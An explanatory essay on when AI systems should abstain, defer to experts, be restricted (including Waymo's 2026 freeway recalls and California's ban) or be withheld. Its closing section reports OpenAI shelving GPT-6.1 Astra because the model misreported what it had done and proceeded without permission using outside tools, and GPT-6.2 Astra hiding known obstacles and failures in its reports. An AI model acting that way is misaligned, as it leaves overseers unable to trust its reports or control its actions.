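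The system still has a 40% chance of misdirecting the water-damaged letter, so keeping it is only the better of two poor options. If the post office can return the letter to its sender at a loss of 3, it should do that. A system that can both defer and decline should compare the losses from keeping the case, deferring it and declining it, because declining can still be the best choice even when deferring is possible.

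The value of *q* depends on what information the expert has. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who may have information that the system lacks, perhaps for privacy reasons. In one of their examples, the expert easily separates two categories that the system could not separate with any amount of training data. A doctor who can talk to the patient has this kind of advantage. Escalating such cases can help even though repairing the system's weights would not.

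### How a system learns to defer

The deferral rule needs two probabilities for every case, and the developer has neither. Mozannar and Sontag's method gives the system one additional output. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories gets an eleventh output, "defer", and the eleven scores always add up to 1. During training, each example has a correct answer *y* and a record of whether the expert got it right. The loss on that example is

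−log *s*(*y*) − [expert right] · log *s*(defer),

where *s* is the score and the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Every example pushes up the score of the correct answer. An example that the expert got right also pushes up the score for deferring.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores lead to the same decisions as the deferral rule when there is no penalty for asking the expert. The score for each answer becomes its probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the score for deferring becomes *q*/(1 + *q*). On the water-damaged envelope, the system's best answer would score 0.6/1.5, or 40%, and deferring would score 0.5/1.5, or 33%, so the system would keep the envelope.

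The method requires a record of the expert's past performance, which can be expensive to collect. In the photograph experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of the training photographs. They trained a second model on these labels to predict when the person would be wrong and used its predictions to fill in the other 50,000. The second model only had to predict whether the person would make a mistake, not which one.

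Training a system together with its expert can also change what the system is good at. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulated problems in which a very simple classifier could not fit all the data and the expert was good at one part of it. When they made the classifier ignore examples that the expert got right, the team's accuracy was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than when they trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately. Without that change, the joint method did no better than separate training. However, a system trained this way is poor at whatever the expert handles, which becomes a problem when the expert is unavailable.

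A developer who cannot change a system can still learn when it should defer. Mao analyzes a two-stage method that leaves the predictor alone and trains only the function that assigns each case to an expert. The predictor therefore cannot specialize, but its existing strengths remain useful.

Dividing the cases in a way that works well on average can still treat some people worse. Mozannar and Sontag also studied a system that labels tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, and measured how much more often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the tweets were divided between the two by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 45 points. A combination can be less fair than either of its parts if, for example,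 the expert gets to correct most of one group's false alarms while the other group's stay with the system. With a different simulated expert, whose own gap was 8 points, the combined gap was 15. Testing the system and the expert separately would not have revealed these combined gaps, so a developer has to test them together.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the system should compare itself with whichever expert is best for the case. Adding an expert cannot make the best possible team worse, because the system can ignore it. But *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that an additional expert can harm training. If a developer extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss to eight experts and six of them get an example right, that example has seven times its normal influence on the network. Examples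 that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and gives less weight to the doubtful cases, where the choice of who should answer matters most.

One earlier remedy rewards only a single correct expert on each example. Training then lowers the scores of all the others, including those who were right, and an early lead for one expert tends to grow. A specialist in a rare kind of case may end up receiving no cases, even though a system often needs that specialist for the cases it handles badly. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues instead estimate each expert's reliability separately. Of the methods they compared, theirs was the only one that stayed stable as they added experts, kept the rare specialists in use and beat a classifier working alone on every real data set.

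Other recent work allows for experts who change. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose what information to buy for the expert as well as whom to ask. An otherwise second-best expert can become the right choice if, say, seeing a customer's transaction history prevents enough mistakes to cover its price. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers clinicians who work in shifts and become less accurate when tired. The system finds out only whether the option it chose gave the right answer. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the system's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule of the same kind by an amount that grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) over *T* cases. The bound on the average excess per case therefore halves each time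 the number of cases grows eightfold.

This last guarantee requires the system to update its deferral rule as it works. A developer can train the other methods just once, but without further training they will keep sending the same kinds of case to the same experts.

### When each answer makes the next question less likely

The factory system in the previous section answered only when every cutoff consistent with its data gave the same result. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, add one step: whenever the system replies "I don't know", it is told the answer. In their learning task, someone chooses a rule from a known set and presents inputs one at a time, in any order. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or reply "I don't know". One answer outside that margin fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below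 a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

In their example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but does not know who these two are. With three patrons, Ann, Bo and Cy, there are six possible pairings of instigator and peacemaker. Ann and Bo come in on the first night. Only some of the six pairings would lead to a fight, so the owner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which means that Cy is the peacemaker and either Ann or Bo is the instigator. If all three come the next night, the owner can predict peace, despite never having seen that group together. If Ann comes alone, the owner has to say "I don't know" once more, but whether a fight follows will show which of Ann and Bo is the instigator.

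Each "I don't know" rules out at least one possibility, so the number of such replies is at most one less than the number of possibilities. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner gives at most 89 such replies. An owner who memorized the outcome for each group might give 1,024, one for every possible group.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) compares this setting to Chow's rule with an infinite penalty for errors and a finite one for refusals. Ruling out errors entirely can lead to many refusals. Suppose that an alarm should sound only when certain features are all present, and the learner has to work out which of 40 features matter. Li and colleagues note that a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong could need on the order of a million "I don't know" replies. Noisy answers also increase the number of refusals. Under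 their bound, a learner needs about 740 tosses to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The guarantee of accuracy also depends on the true rule being among those the learner considers. A bar owner who assumes that only one patron instigates fights could be confidently wrong if there are two.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Li and colleagues designed their framework for agents that explore. In one of their examples, an agent looks for the cheapest route through a network and does not know the price of one road. It provisionally assumes the road is free, drives down it and learns the price. This is a sensible response to "I don't know" when the worst outcome is an expensive trip, but trying whatever is unknown can be ruinous in the Heaven or Hell problem described earlier.

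Plaut and colleagues use a measure of performance that counts such mistakes in full. Many definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell adds no regret from the second step onward, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and a mentor from the same place and let each follow its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, almost the largest possible, which the agent could have avoided by asking one question on the first step. The mentor does not have to be perfect, since the agent only aims to do nearly as well as the mentor.

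An agent that has to ask about everything never becomes self-sufficient, so it must be able to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible *local generalization*. Describe each situation *s* by *n* numbers, and let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in it. Write *m*(*s*) for the action the mentor would take. The assumption is that, for any two situations *s* and *s*′,

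|*μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *s* and *s*′)

for some constant *L*. In words, advice given for a similar situation is nearly as safe as advice given for this one, and the possible loss grows with the distance. If a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot. This would fail if the danger jumped sharply at 3 mm, unless the description of the spots placed those two sizes far apart.

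The algorithm combines this assumption with an ordinary learning method that predicts what the mentor would do:

1. The learning method proposes an action for the current situation.
2. The agent looks through its stored requests for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold *ε*, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the example.
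4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning method keeps improving.

The agent therefore never takes an action on its own unless the mentor has taken it in a similar situation. A wrong proposal can still get through, but local generalization limits the added danger each time to *L* × *ε*. A smaller threshold makes the agent safer but makes it ask more often.

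Requests become rarer because each stored example makes its surroundings familiar. Leaving aside wrong proposals, two stored examples of the same action must be more than *ε* apart, and only so many points with that spacing fit into a limited region. Once they cover the region, the agent has nothing unfamiliar left to ask about. Plaut and colleagues make *ε* smaller the longer the agent is to run, at a rate that keeps both the danger and the number of requests under control. They prove that, apart from constants and a logarithm, the agent's regret and its number of requests both grow no faster than

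*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)).

The exponent is always below 1, so both averages per step shrink toward zero. The rate depends heavily on *n*. Covering a line of length 1 with points spaced 0.1 apart takes about ten examples, a square takes about a hundred, and a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion. The table shows what the formula implies for requests, leaving out the constants.

| Dimensions (*n*) | Exponent | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Increase in *T* needed to halve that share |
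|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.83 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 0.92 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 0.95 | 53% | about 4 million times |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

A camera image contains millions of numbers. Even if it were compressed to a hundred, the guarantee would have almost no practical value, and Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask for help far less often. The agent in the theorem also starts with no knowledge, and the researchers expect that an initial set of examples could improve the bounds significantly.

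Two other conditions are harder to satisfy. The agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to never mistaking an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, and nobody knows how to build a detector that can do this. The mentor's behavior also has to be simple enough to learn. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that without some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy may be, any algorithm whose requests for help become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even with local generalization and a mentor who could always have avoided catastrophe.

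### What changes if the system cannot learn

If an agent follows the same procedure but stores nothing, a situation it asks about today will be just as unfamiliar tomorrow. As long as the mix of cases stays the same, each case has the same probability *p* of being unfamiliar, and the expected number of requests over *T* cases is

*p* + *p* + … + *p* = *pT*.

When an agent learns, the terms in this sum shrink as answers accumulate, which is the only reason the total grows more slowly than *T*. If a system without memory handles a million cases a day and 1% are unfamiliar, it will send 10,000 requests on its first day and 10,000 on its thousandth. At three minutes per request, answering them takes 500 hours of human work every day.

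The guarantee on regret fails for a similar reason. If the system mishandles a fixed share of the cases it treats as familiar, nothing reduces that share, so the losses also grow in proportion to *T*. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a fixed system deployed with a human helper will gradually need less help.

Such a system can still have good reason to ask for help, because the deferral rule compares losses one case at a time and does not depend on the system learning anything. Suppose the system would be right on 60% of the unfamiliar cases and the expert on 95%, and that an error counts as a loss of 20 and a question as a loss of 1. The average loss is then 8 if the system keeps a case and 2 if it hands the case over. Each request saves 6, however long the system has been running, so the benefit of escalation grows in proportion to *T*, just as the number of requests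 does. The developer therefore has to budget for the people who answer as a permanent part of the system.

The learning can be as modest as keeping a searchable memory, like the list of examples in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm or the banking agent's notes. Developers can also collect the experts' answers themselves and use them to train the next version. The system then asks for help at a steady rate between updates, and the rate falls after each successful one. The rate can also rise if the system moves to a new city or its users start asking about something new.

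### A language model that hands over conversations

Customer service already works this way on a large scale. In October 2024 the software company Salesforce put Agentforce, its AI agent, on its own help website. According to Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), the agent had more than half a million conversations in its first six months and resolved over 84% of customers' questions. Salesforce reports that 4% of conversations went to a human support engineer and says "we do not aim to lower this rate". At that rate, half a million conversations produce 20,000 handovers, and the five million that the company has since passed would produce 200,000.

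The handoff rate fell from 26% at launch to 5% at around a million conversations, according to Bernard Slowey, the Salesforce executive in charge of the help site, in *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*. Better answers could explain this fall, but so could stricter criteria for handing customers over, and Salesforce says it constantly adjusts the mix of agent and human support.

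Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies and benefits from presenting a low handover rate as a success. By its own figures, though, the agent resolved about 84% of questions and passed 4% of conversations to a person. If both percentages describe roughly the same conversations, about one in eight ended with neither an answer nor a person. Salesforce later put the share resolved "instantly" at 63%, which may be a stricter measure. For customers who got neither, the agent's failure to hand over mattered more than how well the support engineers would have done.

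## The case for removing the tasks it does badly

A system that doesn't recognize a hard case can't decline it or hand it over. Capability restriction avoids this problem because someone decides in advance which kinds of cases the system will handle. The hospital in the earlier example can stop using its system on scans without a chest tube, and a technician can sort the scans by looking for the tube. The system might have been 99% confident that one of those patients was healthy, but that no longer matters because it never reads the scan.

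Setting a restriction also takes less knowledge than building a failure detector. If the system is right on 70% of the scans without a tube, a detector has to separate the bad 30% from the rest, and the two may look alike. The hospital only needs to know the 70%. It can then apply Chow's rule to the whole group and exclude it when average accuracy is below the threshold of 1 − *R*/*W*. (Learning theorists have studied a similar idea, in which a system rejects a whole population of cases at once.)

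People outside the hospital can check whether the system follows a restriction too. An inspector can count the scans without a tube that the system has read, and there should be none. To check a confidence threshold, the inspector would have to find out how confident the system was about each scan and whether that confidence was accurate.

### How regulators and companies set a boundary

For a driverless car, the boundary is the operational design domain, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve. According to Waymo, on November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a larger domain that added San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state, and allowed the company to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to approve an updated passenger safety plan. CPUC staff collected responses from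 outside parties and issued their decision in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

The car's route-planning software can enforce any part of the boundary that appears on a map. If freeways are off limits, the software leaves them out of every route. The car can avoid mapped roadworks without being able to recognize them or detect that it handles them badly. Weather limits are harder to enforce because someone has to notice that the weather has changed.

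A regulator can enforce the boundary through the company's permit, which the DMV can amend, suspend or attach conditions to. According to the California State Assembly, a software error switched off the driving system in a car made by Pony.ai, another developer, and the car hit barriers in the road. The DMV gave the company its permit back in late 2022 but required a safety driver in the car. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) describes rules approved in April 2026 under which police can also cite the company that owns a driverless car for the car's traffic violations.

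### Waymo and the freeway closures of 2026

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public on November 12, 2025, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes more than a year of freeway trips with employees and other guests before the launch, as well as tests over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

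Five months later, on April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives these dates. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

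On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the causes. According to the filing, the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the second fault might have recognized the cones and driven between them anyway, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

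Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 cars in its fleet that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The filing lists 13 entries into construction zones and mentions "other events" without counting them. The first version, which NHTSA received on June 17, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the July amendment, new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and enabled Remote Assistance to do more if a car entered one. The company began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and finished installing it by June 29.

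It didn't work. Rivers reports that the next recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that this happened on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another car tried to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars drive across the lanes to slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

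The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, one day before the first anniversary of public freeway rides. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only to California, but by November 17 Waymo had also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. The company had allowed it in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto. On November 19 Waymo filed the recall of 4,488 cars described earlier. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and Rivers reported no final fix as of November 30. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents in this recall had caused no collisions or injuries.

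The two recalls together list at least 24 entries in about seven months. Whatever the cars detected did not keep them out, but people looking at several incidents together could see the problem quickly. After the seven entries in May, Waymo restricted freeway driving in one day but took six weeks to get new software into every car. While the restriction lasted, it worked because it kept the cars off the freeways where they could enter closed lanes.

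Deciding when to lift the restriction was harder. Waymo lifted it twice in 2026, after the April and May incidents, and both times its cars later drove into closures again. The first incident in the November recall came 14 weeks after the cars started returning to freeways, so a trial of a month or two might have looked successful.

The autumn incidents also weaken the argument that a company can be left to set its own limits. In a June statement reprinted by The Washington Times (2026), Waymo emphasized that its May restriction had been voluntary. But between October 1 and November 6, its cars entered closed lanes eight times. Waymo had the same kind of evidence as in May but, for whatever reason, this time it updated the software and kept its cars on the freeways. They entered closed lanes three more times before the DMV stepped in. A company loses business when it restricts its own service,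 so it helps if someone else can impose the restriction.

### How wide the boundary should be

Restricting a whole class of tasks gives up many cases that would have gone well. When Waymo pulled its robotaxis from freeways, passengers mostly lost time. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that freeway routes in the Bay Area cut ride times by as much as half. The app chose a freeway only if it would make the trip substantially faster, so the restriction affected the trips for which freeways were most useful. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that before freeway service began, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that robotaxis took longer to cross the city than ordinary taxis.

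Removing a narrower set of tasks would give up less, but someone has to be able to identify that set in advance. Suppose that out of 1,000 freeway trips, 100 come to a lane closure, and the car wrongly enters two of the closures. Half the closures, including one of those two, are on a published schedule. Each trip sent by city streets counts as a loss of 1. The last two columns show the total loss if entering a closure is 200 or 2,000 times as bad as a detour.

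| Boundary | Trips diverted | Closures entered | Total loss (entry = 200) | Total loss (entry = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Avoid scheduled closures | 50 | 1 | 250 | 2,050 |
| Avoid every closure | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoid all freeways | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Avoiding every closure would be best, but nobody has a complete list of closures. Of the boundaries a company can enforce, avoiding scheduled closures is better when the penalty for entering a closure is 200, and avoiding all freeways is better when it is 2,000. The two are equally good at 950. Waymo's June measures included better identification of planned construction zones, which moved it from avoiding all freeways toward avoiding only scheduled closures. The DMV then put it back to avoiding all freeways.

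In this example, a freeway ban diverts 998 trips that would have gone fine to stop two that would not. That can still be the right choice, just as a town can be right to close a cracked bridge even though most cars would have crossed safely. But the detour must not be too dangerous, so the loss assigned to it has to include crashes on city streets. These happen even to a company whose cars, by its own figures, crash less often than human drivers.

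### Where a boundary fails

The traffic break on Interstate 280 shows the main weakness of restriction. A map can mark a freeway, but it can't list traffic breaks in advance, because they are temporary and police create them while moving. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that the car couldn't recognize the blockade. A boundary that excluded only traffic breaks would have been useless to that car, which would have had to recognize a traffic break to obey the boundary. The DMV could keep Waymo's cars away from traffic breaks on freeways only by excluding the cars from freeways altogether.

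Restricting a system is most useful when it is easier to recognize an excluded case than to predict that the system will fail at it. For example, looking for a chest tube is easier than diagnosing the patient, and finding a freeway on a map is easier than working out what a row of cones means. If recognizing the excluded cases is as hard as doing the task, the restriction brings back the detection problem it was meant to avoid.

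Conditions can also change after a trip has begun. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, on faster roads a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross would slow down but not stop. Detection worked to some extent here, but the response was wrong. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and NHTSA (2026) lists tighter weather limits and changes to the company's maps as an interim remedy. Such limits can keep cars from setting out in a storm, but if a storm starts while a passenger is on the way home, the car is already outside its limits and needs a safe way to end the trip. On a city street it might pull over. On a freeway, a minimal risk condition is harder to reach, and a stopped car is itself a hazard.

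A restriction can also fail to cover every situation where a fault occurs. Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for hand signals at intersections. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Misreading police instructions may be a single fault that occurs both on freeways and in cities. If so, a freeway ban addresses only the freeway cases. Waymo repaired the intersection problem by November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

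Repairs need checking too. The same article reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The investigation covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

### Showing that a restriction can end

California's freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that its corrective action has been effective. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that this means proving the cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Some arithmetic suggests how much evidence that might take. If a car enters a share *p* of the closures it meets, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row without entering any is

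(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one road closure in a thousand would need to see them pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. Cars that entered one in a thousand would have about a 5% chance of passing that many without an entry. The closures would also have to resemble those the cars will meet later, and the software would have to stay the same throughout, since an update could introduce new faults.

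The ban makes this evidence harder to collect because driverless cars that stay off freeways don't encounter freeway closures. One solution is to test with a trained specialist on board. Waymo plans to continue doing this on highways, according to Paoletto, although KQED reports that the California order covers testing as well as ordinary service. Simulation can supply some of the remaining evidence. Either approach changes the restriction from a permanent exclusion into a condition on how the system may operate, as happened with Pony.ai.

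### What a boundary means for a language model

People can use the same text box in a general-purpose language model to shorten an email, ask about a rash or get help with a will, and they can switch between these tasks in a single conversation. Someone might ask for help with a letter to a landlord and mention, five messages later, that they have stopped sleeping and see no way out. The conversation is now about mental health, but nothing like a freeway ramp marks where it changed.

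Some boundaries are still easy to enforce because they limit what the model is connected to. A model that has no access to a bank's payment system cannot send a payment, however confident it is that it should. A company can also give a model a narrow job, such as sorting incoming invoices, and give it nothing else.

Excluding a topic is harder because some person or program has to recognize it. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations involve medical advice, which the developer has decided to exclude. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It blocks 950 of the medical conversations and misses 50. It also blocks 1,980 conversations that had nothing to do with medical advice, so about two-thirds of the conversations it blocks should have been allowed. Recognizing that a conversation is about medicine is still much easier than recognizing that a particular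 piece of medical advice is wrong, so an imperfect restriction may be better than relying on the model to notice its own errors.

If lawmakers regulate what companies offer, they can avoid sorting conversations. Illinois did this in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. One of the act's stated purposes is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unlicensed AI systems. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

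An investigator can check compliance by looking at what a company advertises and sells, without reading every conversation or judging whether the advice was good. But people also talk about their troubles to chatbots not marketed as therapists. Help with the letter to the landlord could turn into something very close to therapy, even though no company offered it.

A developer can instead exclude a task through its contracts. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Anthropic had never included this use in its contracts with the US Department of War, and it refused to add it even though the department threatened to remove Anthropic's models from its systems. Enforcing the exclusion this way did not require a model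 to recognize that it was helping to aim a weapon. But a contract binds only the customer who signs it, and that customer can look for another supplier. A developer may also struggle to find out about a breach, particularly on a classified network.

Amodei objected that present systems are not reliable enough, and Anthropic offered to work with the department on improving them, so better models could in principle end the exclusion. But the Illinois act depends on licences. Even if a model did better than most human therapists, a licensed therapist would still have to conduct the session.

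## The case for not building or deploying the system

If nobody can predict where a system will fail, the only sure way to prevent its failures is not to use it at all. That also gives up all the work the system would have done well, so the case for withholding it depends on how much harm the other responses would fail to prevent.

### Errors that get past the safeguards

Abstention and escalation do nothing about failures the system doesn't detect. Even the good detector in the earlier example let 20 errors in every 1,000 cases reach users as ordinary answers, or 20,000 in a million. Users can't easily spot these errors because the system was confident in those answers.

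A safeguard that people can see may also make them less careful. Suppose that without the detector, the system makes 100 errors in every 1,000 cases. Users know this, so they check its answers and catch 85 of the errors, and 15 get through. With the detector, the system replies "I don't know" to many hard questions, and users assume it knows the answers to the rest. Only 20 errors now reach them, but if they catch just four, 16 get through. The detector cuts the errors that reach users to a fifth, so it stops helping once users miss five times as large a share of them. Real users may relax much less than this. To find out, the developer has to count the errors that get past both the system and its users, since selective risk measures only those that get past the system.

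The people harmed by the remaining errors may never have agreed to the risk. A Waymo passenger accepts some danger in return for a ride, but a road worker behind a row of cones faces danger without agreeing to it or getting a ride. A company that ignores bystanders' losses may set a lower threshold for letting the system answer. Suppose that a refusal means a loss of 1 for the company, and that an error means a loss of 5 for the company and 95 for a bystander. By Chow's rule, a company that counts only its own losses should have the system answer whenever it has more than an 80% chance of being right (1 − 1/5). If the company also counted the bystander's loss, the threshold would be 99% (1 − 1/100).

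A law that made the company pay for all the harm would correct the threshold without keeping the system off the market. But the bystander would still bear a risk for someone else's benefit. Applied strictly, that objection would rule out human drivers too, so anyone who favors withholding the system needs a reason to treat its risk differently. One possible reason is that copies of a system share its faults. When Waymo found that its software mishandled closed lanes, it had to recall all its driverless cars.

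### Objecting to deployment and objecting to construction

These objections all concern deployment, so a developer could still build a system, test it and hold it back until it is fit for use. For example, a driverless car kept in a garage can't drive into a closed lane, and its engineers may learn how to repair it.

People who object to building a system believe it could do harm before anyone releases it. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using its latest models internally, under controls similar to those for outside users. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards that begin during research, when the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A company that contains a model during research must think it could do damage at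 that stage.

Withholding a finished system is also harder than not building it. The developer has already spent money on it and will want a return. A thief could copy it, and a new chief executive could decide to release it.

The objection to building a system is strongest when its first serious failure might be impossible to undo. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers who oppose building artificial superintelligence, discuss this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page "Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?" argues that people cannot learn by trial and error with superintelligence, as they usually do with other technology. This would be the Heaven or Hell problem with everyone's future at stake. The worry hardly applies to a program that reads X-rays, so anyone who objects to building a system has to explain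 what makes that system so dangerous.

### The incompetence gap

Supporters of withholding an AI system often worry more about its incompetence as it becomes more capable, because people give a better system harder and more important work. The *incompetence gap* is the difference between what an AI system attempts and what it can reliably do. A pocket calculator has almost no gap, since it attempts only arithmetic. A general-purpose language model will attempt nearly anything that its developer hasn't trained it to refuse.

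The gap can widen even while a system improves at everything. Suppose an old model succeeds at 95% of tasks that would take a person an hour, but is so poor at day-long tasks that nobody uses it for them. A new model succeeds at 99% of the hour-long tasks and 80% of the day-long ones, so people start giving it day-long tasks, which become half its work.

| Model | Hour-long tasks | Failures | Day-long tasks | Failures | Total failures |
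|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| New | 500 | 5 | 500 | 100 | 105 |

The new model is better at both kinds of task but fails about twice as often. Its failures are probably worse, because a mistake in a day's work is harder to find and may take longer to undo. If its users had kept to hour-long tasks, failures would have fallen from 50 to 10. The gap therefore depends on both how good a system is and which tasks people give it, and capability restriction could close it. The table doesn't count the failures of the people who used to do the day-long tasks, so it doesn't show that the new model made anyone worse off.

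### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In the Wall Street Journal, Zeff (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds.

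The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways and was not reliable enough to release safely. It was more deceptive with users about what it had and had not done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

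Both faults undermine escalation. The model goes ahead when it should ask, and if it then misreports what it did, its user may never find out. Giving it someone to consult would not help much, because it doesn't consult people when it should. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model without access to outside tools, but that would have removed much of its advantage, which was doing long tasks alone. Withholding the model was a reasonable choice here, even for someone who usually prefers milder responses.

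The decision met the objection to deploying the model but not the objection to building it, because OpenAI's researchers found the faults by testing a finished model. The company then worked on improving the safety of future models, which Zeff reports it expected to be even more capable. It also did not hold back the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published four weeks later, covers another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

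The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, seven weeks after the decision. According to the highlights of OpenAI's safety findings that Mowshowitz reproduces, the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI had released. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report from the technology site The New Stack that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but notes that the headline doesn't give the basis for comparison.

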